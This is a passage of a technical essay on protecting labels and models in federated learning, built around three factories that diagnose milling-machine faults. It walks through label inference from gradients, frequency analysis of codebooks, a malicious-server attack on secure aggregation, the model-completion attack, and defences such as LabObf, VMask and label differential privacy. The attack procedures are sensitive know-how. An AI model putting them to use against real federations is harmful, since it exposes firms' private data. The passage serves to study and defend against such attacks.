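Softmax probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the gradient is negative for the true class and positive for every other class. For example, scores of (1, 4, 0, 2, 0) give probabilities of about (0.04, 0.82, 0.01, 0.11, 0.01). If the machine has tool wear, the gradient is about (0.04, −0.18, 0.01, 0.11, 0.01). If it has bearing damage, the gradient is about (0.04, 0.82, 0.01, −0.89, 0.01). The network's diagnosis is wrong in the second case, but the negative entry still identifies the true label.

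Each score includes a constant called the bias, which has the same gradient as the score. After a single training step, the client's new bias is the old one minus the step size η times the gradient. The server has both biases and usually η, so it can calculate the gradient by subtracting the new bias from the old one and dividing by η. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, compared the result with the gradient inside the client and measured no difference. The method doesn't depend on the kind of data. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) uses the signs of these gradients to recover the labels of texts that a language model is learning to classify.

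Label encryption replaces y with a codeword T that contains three 1s. If each block of five outputs has its own softmax, the gradient in every block is p − T, which has exactly one negative entry. Together, the three negative entries reveal the codeword, for example (9, 4, 1).

If one softmax covers all fifteen outputs, the error has three logarithms instead of one, and the gradient becomes 3pᵢ − Tᵢ. In an untrained network every probability is close to 1/15, so the gradient is about −0.8 in the three correct places and 0.2 in the other twelve. The gradient is never negative in an incorrect place, but in a correct place it turns positive once the probability there passes one third, so later in training the server may find only one or two parts of the codeword.

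Either way, the server learns that the recording's label is (9, 4, 1) without learning that this means imbalance. This gives the label some protection, but only if the clients also hide the public key from the server, or at least the list that pairs messages with machine states. In a group of only five numbers, anyone can work out a secret key from the public one. A server that knew the public key (3, 9, 5) would look for exponents a and b such that 3^a · 9^b leaves a remainder of 5 modulo 11. The pair (3, 0) works and decrypts (9, 4, 1) to message 4.

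### Counting codewords

A fixed codebook is a substitution cipher, and the classic way to break one is to count how often each symbol appears.

Real updates usually come from a batch of recordings, which makes the signs of the gradient less informative. Suppose an untrained network with five ordinary outputs gives every state a probability of 0.2. It trains on 50 recordings, of which 30 show normal running, 10 tool wear, 5 imbalance, 3 bearing damage and 2 overheating. The average gradient is (−0.40, 0, 0.10, 0.14, 0.16). Only normal running has a negative entry, although all five states occur in the batch.

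The sizes of the entries still contain the counts. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Secure Aggregation*, show that the average gradient for class i equals the average probability minus λᵢ/B, where B is the batch size and λᵢ the number of examples in the class. Rearranged, this is

λᵢ = B × (average pᵢ − gradientᵢ).

For bearing damage, the calculation gives 50 × (0.20 − 0.14) = 3. The server can't observe the average probability on private recordings, so it has to estimate it, which is easy for an untrained network and harder later in training.

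With encrypted labels, the same sum gives a count for each part of the codewords, but some codewords share parts. In the example codebook, tool wear is (3, 9, 4) and overheating is (3, 9, 1), so the server would count them together in the first two blocks. It could find out which complete codewords exist by running the partly trained model on unlabelled recordings from a similar machine.

Now suppose the server has worked out how often each codeword occurs in a factory's data, and knows from general experience with milling machines how common each state is:

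| Codeword | Share of the factory's recordings | State that is usually about this common |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 4) | 60% | Normal running |
| (3, 9, 4) | 20% | Tool wear |
| (9, 4, 1) | 10% | Imbalance |
| (4, 5, 1) | 7% | Bearing damage |
| (3, 9, 1) | 3% | Overheating |

Five codewords can stand for five states in 120 different ways. The server sorts both lists by size, and one way is left.

The match is more reliable with more data. Of the third factory's 1,000 recordings, about 100 should show imbalance and 70 bearing damage. If the recordings were independent, chance would reverse that order about once in a hundred cases. In a batch of 50, the expected counts fall to 5 and 3.5, and the order would reverse roughly one time in four. Recordings made one after another on the same machine are not independent, so the risk of a mistake is higher than these figures. Normal running is hard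 to mistake for another class because it makes up 60% of recordings.

To use frequency analysis, an attacker also needs a fair idea of each state's usual share of the recordings, which differs between plants. A factory could defeat the attack by balancing its training data so that each state makes up 20%. To match 600 recordings of normal running, the third factory would have to use each of its 30 recordings of overheating twenty times. Old ciphers hid letter frequencies by giving common letters several symbols. This is harder with a network, because it would have to predict which of several randomly chosen codewords belongs to a recording.

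Balanced data wouldn't protect the labels from someone who knows of a particular event. If the server's operator hears that a factory replaced several spindle bearings in March, and the updates from February show one codeword becoming more common, that codeword probably means bearing damage. An attacker can also use brute force when there are few classes. *LEA* (2026), an attack for feature-only partners in vertical federated learning, tries the possible permutations of the labels. A defence based on a label mapping table weakened it only "to some extent".

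### How well the attacks work in practice

Perifanis and Pavlidis built a small federation for a summer school in Paris, using a network that recognises ten kinds of sketches. In one test, a client took a single training step on five drawings: a line, a circle, a square, a triangle and a star. They chose drawings that the network got badly wrong. The server guessed the labels from the five most negative gradients and got four right.

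The simpler rule missed the line because the network had also misclassified the triangle as a line, with high confidence. The probabilities for "line" across the five drawings therefore added up to slightly more than one, which made the gradient slightly positive, at 0.0049. A more elaborate rule scored all 252 possible sets of five labels and also used the size of the weight gradients. It found the right set, but only when its tuning parameter was between about 0.0008 and 0.019. An attacker wouldn't know in advance which value to use, so four out of five is the safer figure.

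The server also tried to reconstruct the drawings and mostly failed. The client had drawn its "triangle" as a single diagonal stroke, but the server produced a neat triangle. Every reconstruction had a larger pixel error than a blank canvas would have had. The clients in this test trained only the last layer, and updates to a whole network reveal more about the inputs. Still, the test suggests that labels can leak even when the underlying data do not.

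In the factory example, the largest client takes 600 training steps before it sends anything, and the gradient changes after each one, which makes the attack harder than it would be after a single step. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (Chen and Vikalo, 2024) describes an attack designed for these conditions. The server uses a small data set of its own to measure how much probability the current model wrongly gives to each class. It then looks for the label counts that best explain the client's update. When the client trains for several passes, the server simulates how the errors shrink during training and adjusts the counts until the simulated model matches the one it received.

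Chen and Vikalo report nearly perfect recovery from untrained models, and high accuracy with several passes over the data, uneven clients and different training methods. Untrained models are the most exposed because, as a network improves, its probabilities approach the true labels and the gradient shrinks towards zero for every class. To count codewords, a server would therefore do best to save the updates from the first rounds.

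The server's own data set is a more serious problem for label encryption than frequency analysis is. If that data set contains one labelled recording of each state, the server can run those recordings through the model once training is well under way and work out the codebook from the outputs.

Other attacks try to infer what share of a client's data belongs to each class, which for a factory amounts to its failure rates. In *Fed-Listing* (2026), a server collects one client's last-layer gradients over many rounds. It also simulates federations on similar data to learn which gradients go with which shares. The method targets graph neural networks and also assumes that the server has data with the same labels as the clients. *Whispers of Data* (2025) simulates virtual clients for the same purpose, and notes that the noise some federations add to their updates makes existing attacks of this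 kind less accurate.

Leaving a federation can also reveal a firm's labels. A firm that withdraws may ask the others to remove the influence of its data from the model, and the difference between the old and new models then depends on the removed data. *Label Inference Attacks Against Federated Unlearning* reports a success rate of 100% when the clients had evenly distributed data. When a client withdrew 1% of its data, the rate was still between 62.3% and 93%.

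These attacks all target plain labels. The gradient formula gives no reason to think that codewords would be harder to count, but overlapping parts and a larger output layer could make the estimates noisier.

### What secure aggregation adds

Secure aggregation lets a server compute the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any of them separately. In the protocol by Akram and colleagues, the trusted dealer gives each client u a secret number s_u and gives the server s₀ = −(s₁ + s₂ + s₃), here written for three clients. In every round, all parties also compute a new public number H. A client encrypts its value x as

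(1 + N·x) · H^(s_u),

where N is a large public number and the calculation is modulo N². The server multiplies the three messages. The factors with N combine to 1 + N·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), because every other term contains N² and vanishes. The powers of H combine to H^(s₁ + s₂ + s₃), which the server cancels by multiplying with H^(s₀). It can now read the sum. If one client's message is missing, the powers don't cancel, so the protocol needs an additional procedure in which the remaining clients fill the gap.

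Suppose bearing damage makes up 7% of the recordings in each of the three factories. Without secure aggregation, a successful attack would show the server that the codeword for bearing damage occurs 420 times in the first factory, 210 times in the second and 70 times in the third. With secure aggregation, the server could learn at most that it occurs 700 times in total, so each factory's failure rate would stay private.

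The codebook gains much less, because the server can apply frequency analysis to the total, and the class shares in 10,000 recordings from several plants are likely to be closer to the industry's usual shares than those from a single plant. Akram and colleagues' protocol gives more weight to clients with a large share of the examples of some class. To calculate these weights, the server adds up the encrypted counts for each label and sends the totals to every client. If codewords replaced the labels, these totals would be the counts needed for frequency analysis.

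Estimating label counts from summed updates is hard when there are few classes. Wang and colleagues tested two older attacks on the sum of five clients' updates, with 1,024 images per client. On a dataset with ten classes, the attacks got 3% and 24.5% of the label counts right. On one with 1,000 classes, the better attack reached 98.5%. They attribute the difference to repeated labels, which make that attack less accurate. A classifier with five machine states would have many repeated labels, so attacks on it should perform closer to the ten-class result.

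Perifanis and Pavlidis found a similar decline as they added clients:

| Clients in the sum | Labels the server accounted for | Result of guessing equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 75.0% | 80.0% |

With five or more clients, the server's estimate was less accurate than assuming that all the classes were equally common. That assumption works unusually well here because the clients' labels were spread almost evenly. For a factory with shares of 60, 20, 10, 7 and 3%, it would account for only 60% of the labels. The attack did reveal which classes were missing when there were two or more clients. Two of the ten classes did not occur in any client's data, and the server never assigned a drawing to either of them. That might be enough for a competitor, since it shows which faults occur at all.

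Both sets of results rest on the assumption that the server follows the protocol. Wang and colleagues' own attack, in which the server breaks the protocol, recovered every client's label counts with 100% accuracy on five image collections. The server sends each client a slightly different model, with one layer altered to give the same output for every input. The last layer then receives features that the server chose in advance.

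A small example shows why this defeats the sum. Suppose there are two clients and the last layer has one input feature, which the server has fixed at 1 for the first client and 2 for the second. The gradient of a weight is the gradient of the bias multiplied by the feature. If g₁ and g₂ are the clients' bias gradients for one class, secure aggregation gives the server two sums, for instance

g₁ + g₂ = −0.3 and 1·g₁ + 2·g₂ = −0.5.

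Subtracting the first from the second gives g₂ = −0.2, so g₁ = −0.1. The server also knows the probabilities, because it fixed the features, so the counting formula gives exact results for each client. With encrypted labels, the server would get exact counts of each part of the codewords.

Wang and colleagues consider the attack hard to notice because it changes only 128 numbers in the model and the resulting gradients look much like normal ones. However, the altered model gives the same answer for every recording, so a factory could detect the attack with a quick test on known recordings before each round. Few server operators in an industrial federation would risk being caught, since they probably have contracts with the clients.

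Encrypting the updates takes computing time, and some of the encryption may be unnecessary if the labels leak mainly through the last layer. *FedAHPIP*, a framework tested on industrial data, uses secure aggregation and encrypts only the most sensitive parameters, chosen partly by their risk of leaking labels.

### When a client helps the server

If the third factory gives the server its codebook, a five-line table, label encryption no longer protects anything from the server. The server already has the shared model and can now read its outputs. It can also identify the label behind every codeword it has counted. The factory can reveal all this without breaking any encryption or handing over its recordings.

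Secure aggregation fails more gradually. If the third factory tells the server that 70 of the 700 recordings of bearing damage are its own, the server can work out that the other two factories have 630 together, but not how many each has. In a federation of only two firms, the same subtraction would reveal the other firm's exact count. Akram and colleagues' protocol is designed to protect the individual inputs of honest clients even if the server colludes with some of the others. Secure aggregation with many clients therefore protects private labels better than a shared codebook does.

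A curious client can attempt the subtraction without the server's help. In the averaging example, one shared weight was 0.25, and the third factory had contributed 0.10 with a share of one tenth. That factory can calculate that the other two factories' weights averaged (0.25 − 0.1 × 0.10)/0.9, or about 0.27. By doing this for the whole last layer, it gets their combined update and can apply the same counting methods as the server. It also has the codebook, so it can read the result immediately.

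### Five adversaries, two assets

Outsiders never see the updates, so they threaten the model more than the labels. Label encryption works against a thief with white-box access as long as the thief can neither rebuild the codebook nor retrain the model.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, call an attacker who can only send queries a black-box attacker. Label encryption hinders such an attacker if the service returns randomised codewords and leaves decryption to the customer, because an attacker without the key can learn almost nothing from them. If the service returns "tool wear" in plain words, the attacker has everything needed to train a substitute, even if the model uses coded labels internally.

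The table shows how this applies to the three factories, assuming every client has the codebook and the server has neither the codebook nor the public key.

| Adversary | Working model | Private labels |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with the weights | Label encryption hides the meaning of the outputs until the thief rebuilds the codebook or retrains the model | The outsider has no updates from which to count labels |
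| Outsider who can only send queries | Label encryption helps if the service returns randomised codewords, but not if it returns plain diagnoses | The outsider has no updates from which to count labels |
| Honest-but-curious server | The server has the whole model with coded outputs, and frequency analysis may reveal their meaning | The server can count each client's codewords; secure aggregation restricts it to totals |
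| Client | Label encryption gives no protection, because the client has both the model and the codebook | The client can estimate the other clients' combined counts and read them |
| Server and one client together | Label encryption gives no protection | The server can estimate and read each client's counts; with secure aggregation, it gets only the combined counts of the remaining clients |

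## Hiding labels from partners who hold other features

In a horizontal federation, every client needs the codebook, which limits what label encryption can hide. Vertical federated learning seems to remove this problem because only the active party has labels. For example, if the company that built the milling machines adds its motor-controller logs to a factory's vibration data, the factory could encode its labels with a codebook that nobody else sees.

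Even so, research on vertical federated learning treats a partner like the builder as the main threat to the labels. The builder takes part in every training step and afterwards keeps a network that the factory's labels have shaped. It could use this network to estimate how often a customer's machines fail or start a diagnostic service. To prevent that, the factory has to disguise the labels both in the messages it sends to the builder and in what the builder's network learns.

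### Completing the builder's half of the network

In most vertical systems, a passive party's part of the network is called its bottom model, the list of numbers it sends is an embedding, and the active party's part is the top model. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, describe an attack called model completion, which needs no access to the top model. The builder would carry it out like this:

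1. It follows the protocol honestly until training ends, and keeps its bottom model.
2. It obtains a few labelled recordings, perhaps by paying an employee or from its own service visits.
3. It adds a small classifier with random weights on top of the bottom model.
4. It trains the combined network on the labelled recordings. It also uses its many unlabelled recordings, with the network's own predictions standing in for the missing labels.
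5. It runs all its logs through the completed network, which predicts a label for each, including recordings made after the training.

The attack works because training adjusts the bottom model until its embeddings help separate the machine states. Embeddings of bearing-damage recordings end up close together, so a handful of labelled examples is enough to identify the group. With 70 labelled examples, Fu and colleagues reached an F1 score of 0.76 on a collection of medical images. The full federated model, with all the labels and both parties' features, scored 0.83.

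A secret codebook doesn't prevent this. If the factory encoded imbalance as (9, 4, 1), the embeddings of imbalance recordings would still form a group, and the builder could use its labelled examples to identify that group without seeing or decoding any codewords.

Fu and colleagues also tested a more aggressive version, in which the attacker scales up its own training steps. Its bottom model then learns faster, and the top model comes to rely on it more. This improved the attack and hardly changed the accuracy of the joint model, so the factory would have little reason to suspect it. The attack got weaker as more parties joined but was still a threat with eight. Adding noise to the gradients or compressing them did not stop it.

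Some vertical systems have no top model and add up the parties' outputs instead. Each party then receives the gradient of the final scores and can read the label from its signs, as a server can in horizontal training. Fu and colleagues recovered every training label this way. A factory can prevent this attack by keeping the last layers to itself.

### How much the builder could work out anyway

Some of the attack's success may come from the builder's own features. In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that bottom models mostly extract features, while the top model connects them to labels. They contend that model completion works well only when the classes happen to match natural groups in the data.

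They support this with measurements of mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The highest value in the top model was 13 to 307 times the highest value in the bottom model. They also offer a proof that information about the labels increases with every layer. But this can't be true within a bottom model, because each layer computes its output from the layer before and can't add information about the label. The measurements probably reflect how easy the information is to find rather than how much of it there is.

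A more serious problem with their main experiment is that the way they rescaled the scores made a successful attack look weak. They gave familiar data sets new labels that matched the features less well, such as odd and even for pictures of the ten digits. Because guessing is easier with fewer classes, they then adjusted the scores. For odd and even, they divided the attacker's accuracy by 50% and multiplied it by 10%, so even a perfect attack would have scored only 20%. The completion attack's score fell from 93.9% to 18.7%, and they call its earlier success "largely an illusion". Without the rescaling, the attacker got 93.3% of the new labels right, almost the same as before.

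Liu and colleagues' defence has better support. They move the boundary between the two models towards the input, which gives the passive party fewer layers and the active party more. Moving it by three layers cut the completion attack's accuracy from 83.9% to 64.5% on photographs of house numbers, and from 52.8% to 26.5% on images of ten kinds of objects. The joint model was as accurate as before. On handwritten digits, though, the attack's accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 93.9%.

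Machine faults may be closer to the handwritten digits, since they leave clear traces in vibration and motor current, which is why firms record both. Moving the boundary also makes it easier for the factory to reconstruct the builder's logs, because an embedding that has passed through only a few layers retains more of the original data.

### Encrypted gradients in decision trees

Many vertical systems use decision trees instead of neural networks. A tree sorts recordings by a series of questions, such as whether the motor current is above 14 amperes, until each recording reaches an end point called a leaf. Boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. *SecureBoost* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2019) showed how two companies can use homomorphic encryption to build boosted trees together.

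Suppose the factory has six recordings, three of them normal (label 0) and three faulty (label 1), and the model starts by predicting 0.5 for all of them. The gradient g is the prediction minus the label, so it is 0.5 for a normal recording and −0.5 for a faulty one. Anyone who could read the gradients would know the labels. SecureBoost therefore works like this:

1. The factory encrypts g for each recording, along with a second number h, which here is always 0.25. It sends the ciphertexts to the builder.
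2. The builder sorts the recordings by motor current. For each possible threshold, it multiplies the ciphertexts of the recordings below it. The method uses Paillier encryption, in which the product of two ciphertexts is an encryption of the sum of their messages, so the builder obtains encrypted totals that it can't read.
3. The factory decrypts the totals and calculates how well each threshold separates the labels.
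4. The builder stores the winning threshold in a private table, and tells the factory which recordings fall on each side.

With G and H as the totals of g and h, the score in step 3 is

½ · [G_left²/(H_left + λ) + G_right²/(H_right + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ,

where λ and γ are constants that discourage overly complex trees. Let both be zero. If the normal recordings show 10, 11 and 12 amperes and the faulty ones 15, 16 and 17, a threshold of 14 gives ½ · (3 + 3 − 0) = 3. A threshold of 10.5 gives only 0.6, so the factory chooses 14. The encrypted arithmetic gives the same totals as ordinary addition, and the finished trees are as accurate as trees built on pooled data.

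The builder still learns which recordings are in the same leaf, and so usually belong to the same class, because the parties exchange the lists of record numbers unencrypted. Cheng and colleagues also show that a leaf's score in the first tree would reveal the exact mix of labels in that leaf. With a starting prediction of 0.5, the share of faulty recordings is 0.5 + 0.25w, where w is the leaf's score. In the example, the leaf above 14 amperes has a score of 2, so all its recordings are faulty.

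*Eliminating Label Leakage in Tree-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (Takahashi, Liu and Liu, 2023) describes an attack that uses the lists. The attacker links every two records that share a leaf, and strengthens the link each time they share a leaf in another tree. A standard algorithm then finds densely linked groups, and the attacker combines these groups with its own features to sort the records into classes. The attacker needs no labelled examples, but does need some outside knowledge to tell which class is which.

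Encrypted messages can leak labels from neural networks too. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks* (2021) describes how a passive party can recover labels with high accuracy from homomorphically encrypted training, by training a model to find the labels that best explain the gradients. According to *LabObf* (He, Niu and colleagues, 2024), this works only if the active party's half of the network is just a softmax function.

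Cheng and colleagues reduce the leak in SecureBoost by letting the active party build the first tree alone, from its own features. Partners then help only with the later trees, which correct the remaining errors. Accuracy barely changed on two sets of credit records, falling from 93.5% to 93.3% on one and staying at 81.8% on the other. The majority class made up an average of 81% and 72% of a leaf in the first tree, but only 67% and 64% in the second, which is the first tree a partner would see. These shares are hard to reconcile with the first trees' accuracy of about 92% and 78%, because a tree that predicts each leaf's majority class should be right about as often as that class appears in its leaves. The size of the reduction in leakage is therefore uncertain.

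Label privacy source coding applies the same idea more generally. Before joint training, the active party removes from the labels whatever its own features can predict, and the parties train only on the remainder. The method therefore gives the least protection to labels that depend most on the partner's features. If the factory's vibration data are enough to recognise bearing damage, joint training will reveal little about which recordings show it, but the labels for overheating stay exposed if the factory needs the builder's logs to recognise it.

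### Several codes for one machine state

Of these defences, LabObf is the most similar to label encryption. The active party gives each class two secret codes instead of one. Nothing in a recording indicates which code the factory picked, so He and colleagues add an artificial feature that does.

For the milling machines, the codes could be:

| Machine state | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
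| Normal running | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Tool wear | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Imbalance | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Bearing damage | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Overheating | 1.6 | 3.6 |

For every recording, the factory and the builder each draw a random number between 0 and 200 and add it to their features. The factory trains on the first code if the two numbers sum to 200 or less, and on the second otherwise. The builder reports its number but doesn't know the rule or the codes. To make a prediction, the factory looks up the code nearest to the single number the network outputs, so an output of 2.7 means imbalance.

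The bottom model now learns to separate codes instead of states. Imbalance recordings split into two groups, and neighbouring codes always belong to different states. This makes the embeddings harder to sort by state but also reduces the network's accuracy, because imbalance is misclassified as tool wear when the output is slightly too low.

He and colleagues tested model completion on four data sets, giving the attacker between 90 and 200 labelled examples. They also measured how well the attacker could do with those examples and its own features alone, without the federated model. The table gives all results as percentages:

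| Data | Model accuracy without LabObf | Model accuracy with LabObf | Attack without LabObf | Attack with LabObf | Attack without the federated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon (2 classes) | 77.9 | 73.2 | 63.0 | 50.4 | 61.3 |
| Bank customers (2 classes) | 86.9 | 85.3 | 59.6 | 52.4 | 55.3 |
| Forest cover (7 classes) | 76.9 | 68.2 | 57.2 | 43.7 | 54.0 |
| Faults (3 classes) | 82.9 | 74.4 | 74.2 | 60.2 | 69.0 |

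On the fault data, which are the most relevant to industry, LabObf lowered the attack's accuracy by 14 points and the model's by 8.5, with large differences between runs. However, an attacker who noticed that the bottom model was misleading could discard it, train a new network on the same 90 examples, and get 69% right. The real benefit is therefore closer to 5 points, less than the loss in model accuracy.

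A clear advantage of a defence that acts on the labels is that the builder can't tamper with it. An earlier method, Discorloss, penalises the network during training if the passive party's embeddings correlate with the labels. It cut the attack's accuracy on Epsilon from 62.7% to 51.4%. He and colleagues then let the attacker add four numbers to each embedding to hide the correlation, and the attack's accuracy rose back to 59.0%.

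### Taking away part of the partner's network

*VMask* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prevents the builder from having a complete bottom model and leaves the labels unchanged. It uses secret sharing, which splits each weight in a layer into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. For example, a weight of 0.25 could become 7.31 for the builder and −7.06 for the factory. To multiply the weight by an input of 2, the parties calculate 14.62 and −14.12, which add up to the correct result of 0.5. In the full protocol, they also split the inputs in a similar way. Training continues almost as usual, but the builder has only meaningless numbers in place of that layer's weights.

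Masking every layer would be slow, so the factory has to choose which ones to mask. It trains a shadow model, a network with the same structure as the builder's, on a small set of similar data. After each pass through the data, the factory runs the completion attack on the shadow model. If the attack's success rate is above the factory's limit, the factory masks the layer with the largest gradients so far, then the layer with the next largest, until the rate falls below the limit.

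On a standard dataset with ten object classes, VMask reduced the completion attack's accuracy from 73.6% to 15.3%, while the model's own accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 90.3%. Across five types of network, the average loss of model accuracy was at most 0.34 points. The protection was weaker for text, where the attack remained about 8 points more accurate than it was with a randomly initialised bottom model.

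This is a much better trade-off than LabObf's, but it may not carry over to sensor data. Tan and colleagues point out that the builder can see a masked layer's inputs and outputs. For a simple fully connected layer with n inputs, n different recordings give enough equations to solve for the weights. Each training batch must therefore contain fewer recordings than the layer has inputs. That is easy with images, which have thousands of pixels. In He and colleagues' fault data, however, the attacker had only 23 features, so a batch of 50 would be enough to reveal the first layer. To train the shadow model, the factory also needs data that resemble the builder's logs. Tan and colleagues suggest public data, or records that the parties could not match.

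### Substitute gradients

Yan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LADSG*, combine three measures, because an attacker can use both the bottom model and the gradients it receives.

The active party blurs the labels by training a second network, the teacher, and using its predictions as targets. Suppose the teacher gives the five machine states probabilities of 0.05, 0.80, 0.02, 0.12 and 0.01. The factory keeps the three most likely states, gives the top one a fixed value such as 0.6, and splits the remaining probability equally between the other two. The target becomes (0.2, 0.6, 0, 0.2, 0), which still favours tool wear, but less strongly than the teacher's prediction did.

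To disguise the gradients, the active party draws random numbers with roughly the same average and spread as past gradients, repeating the draw until the numbers pass a test of similarity to the true gradient. It then arranges them in the same size order as the true gradient's values and sends them instead. A filter discards unusually large gradients, which might come from a partner that is scaling up its training steps.

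Yan and colleagues tested all three attacks from Fu and colleagues on six data sets. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 70% to 80% of the time. LADSG reduced their success by 30% to 60%, and the model lost less than 5% of its accuracy. On the data set with ten kinds of objects, the attacker's success rate was 32.5% with blurred labels alone, 29% with substitute gradients alone and 27% with all three measures. Either of the first two measures alone therefore provides most of the protection, and combining all three adds little.

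The substitute gradients also appear to have a weakness in systems without a top model. The true class has the lowest entry in the gradient, and the random numbers are arranged in the same order of size, so the lowest entry stays in the same place. An attacker who looked for the lowest entry instead of a negative one should still find the class that the target favours.

### Changing labels at random

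Unlike these disguises, label differential privacy sets a firm limit on what a partner can learn about a particular label. As Takahashi and colleagues define it, a training method satisfies ε-label differential privacy if, for any two data sets that differ in a single label, no possible result is more than e^ε times as likely with one as with the other. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

The simplest way to achieve this is randomised response. Before training, the factory keeps each true label with probability

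e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1),

where K is the number of classes, and otherwise replaces it with one of the other labels at random. With five states and ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.39, so the factory keeps a label with probability 7.39/11.39, or about 0.65. Each of the four wrong labels has a probability of about 0.09. The true label is therefore 7.39 times as likely as any particular wrong one, which is exactly the limit that the definition sets.

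Suppose the builder knows that 7% of recordings show bearing damage, and somehow sees that the noisy label of one recording is "bearing damage". The odds that this recording really shows bearing damage rise from 7 to 93 to about 52 to 93, which raises the probability from 7% to 36%. More computing power can't extract anything further from that label, even if the builder knows ε and the whole procedure. A secret codebook gives no comparable guarantee. It hides the class names completely while it stays secret, but a single labelled example can reveal what a codeword means everywhere it occurs.

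The guarantee protects individual labels but not failure rates. If 70 of a factory's 1,000 recordings show bearing damage, about 127 will have that label after randomisation. Of these, 45 are correct and 82 belong to other states. Anyone who sees the noisy labels and knows ε can subtract the expected errors and recover a total close to 70. Label differential privacy at this level therefore does little for a firm that mainly wants to hide how often its machines break down.

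Label differential privacy doesn't rule out model completion. The errors it adds to the labels are spread over all the states, so a network can still learn what bearing damage looks like, and the builder can then recognise it in its own logs. *Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), a literature review, cites an attack that stole labels from embeddings despite label differential privacy and noisy gradients. This is consistent with the guarantee, which only limits what the builder learns from a recording's own label. The builder may still be able to predict that label from the pattern in all the other recordings.

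The loss in model accuracy depends heavily on the number of classes. In Tan and colleagues' tests with ten kinds of objects, label differential privacy lowered the completion attack's accuracy from 73.6% to 55.9% and the model's from 90.7% to 87.2%. With 100 classes, the model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 29.2%, even though they counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the top five. This is probably because, according to the formula, the factory would keep only 7% of its labels unchanged at ε = 2 with 100 classes.

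With label differential privacy, five machine states would be much easier to handle, but the added noise would make the labels for rare faults unreliable. In the example, almost two thirds of the recordings labelled as bearing damage show something else. He et al. raise this objection and add that mathematical corrections cannot completely undo the noise and are difficult to apply with more than two classes.

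Takahashi and colleagues partly solve this for decision trees. Noise does the most damage deep in a tree, where each leaf contains few recordings and a few wrong labels can form a majority. In their method, the parties first build the trees together on noisy labels. The active party then privately checks the trees against the true labels and replaces bad branches with new ones that use only its own features, so the partner learns nothing more. The method suits random forests, whose trees don't depend on each other, but not boosted trees like SecureBoost's. It also can't recover the information that the noise destroyed in the partner's features.

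The factory could also choose a larger ε. At ε = 4, it would leave 93% of its labels unchanged, and training would suffer much less. But a noisy label of "bearing damage" would raise the probability that the true label is "bearing damage" from 7% to about 80%.

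## Protecting the model instead of the labels

Label encryption leaves every weight readable, and a client normally has the codebook too. Some researchers therefore protect the weights, either by encrypting them or by building a network that malfunctions without a key. Others argue that a client who can run a model can always copy it, so the owners should mark each copy and trace any leak.

### Training under a divided key

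The simplest way to average weights under homomorphic encryption is to give all clients the same secret key, but any of them could then pass it to the server. Threshold encryption divides the key so that decryption needs several clients.

In a simplified example, the three factories hold the secret shares 3, 5 and 4. The full key is their sum, 12, but nobody computes it. To encrypt the weight 0.25, a factory writes it as 250 thousandths and produces two numbers. One is random, say c₁ = 100. The other is c₀ = 250 − 100 × 12 + 1, which is 60 modulo 1,009. The last 1 in the sum is a small random error.

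To decrypt, each factory multiplies c₁ by its own share and adds a little noise, giving, for example, 301, 499 and 401. These add up to 1,201, and dividing 60 + 1,201 by 1,009 leaves a remainder of 252, so the weight comes out as 0.252. CKKS, a common scheme for machine learning, is approximate in the same way, but it works with polynomials that have thousands of coefficients. With single numbers, anyone could find the first factory's share by dividing 301 by 100 and rounding.

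This version needs all three factories to recover the secret. To let any two recover it, the shares can be points on a straight line that starts at the secret. With a secret of 12 and a slope of 5, the factories would hold 17, 22 and 27. Any two factories can work out the line, and so the secret, but one factory can't do it alone because its point fits every possible secret.

POSEIDON, a system from 2021, runs the whole training process under a divided key. Encrypted arithmetic is limited to addition and multiplication, so POSEIDON replaces the other functions in the network with polynomials. Each multiplication also uses up some of a ciphertext's capacity, which must be restored by a slow procedure called bootstrapping. Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026) report in *HE-OFT* that training a convolutional network this way took ten parties about an hour and a half (5,283 seconds) and would take fifty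 parties an estimated 175 hours.

The factories also couldn't see how training was going, so they wouldn't know when to stop or whether one of them was contributing bad data. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) solves this by occasionally decrypting noisy copies of the model while the encrypted training continues undisturbed.

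### What happens when the clients decrypt the result

Encryption stops protecting the model once the factories decrypt it. Each factory then has a complete copy that it can use or sell, and anyone who obtains a copy can try to extract information about the training data from it.

Yıldırım and colleagues address the second problem by adding random noise to the finished model before its release. POSEIDON's developers had suggested adding noise to each prediction instead, but the privacy loss then grows with every query. If one answer has a privacy loss of ε = 0.01, a thousand answers can have a total loss of ε = 10. When the noise is in the model itself, the privacy loss stays the same however often people use the model.

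In a test on handwritten characters, a model trained under encryption and given noise only at release had a test loss of 1.09 and an estimated ε of 4.32. When the clients instead added noise to their updates in every round, the loss was 2.37 and the estimated ε was 7.26. Yıldırım and colleagues estimated ε from the success of simulated attacks, so a better attack could raise the estimates. The noise protects the people or machines in the training data, but it does not prevent resale, because the released model is supposed to work well.

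### A model that nobody receives

HE-OFT never decrypts the model at all. It relies on a large public network that somebody else has already trained, and works like this:

1. Every client takes the same public network and leaves it unchanged. On its own data, it trains a small add-on, called an adapter, and a new last layer.
2. The client keeps the adapter. It multiplies the changes in its last layer by its number of examples in each class, encrypts the results, and sends them to the server with its encrypted class counts.
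3. The server adds up the contributions and divides them by the total counts, all under encryption. This gives the shared last layer.
4. To classify a recording, a client runs it through the public network, with or without its adapter, and sends the encrypted features to the server.
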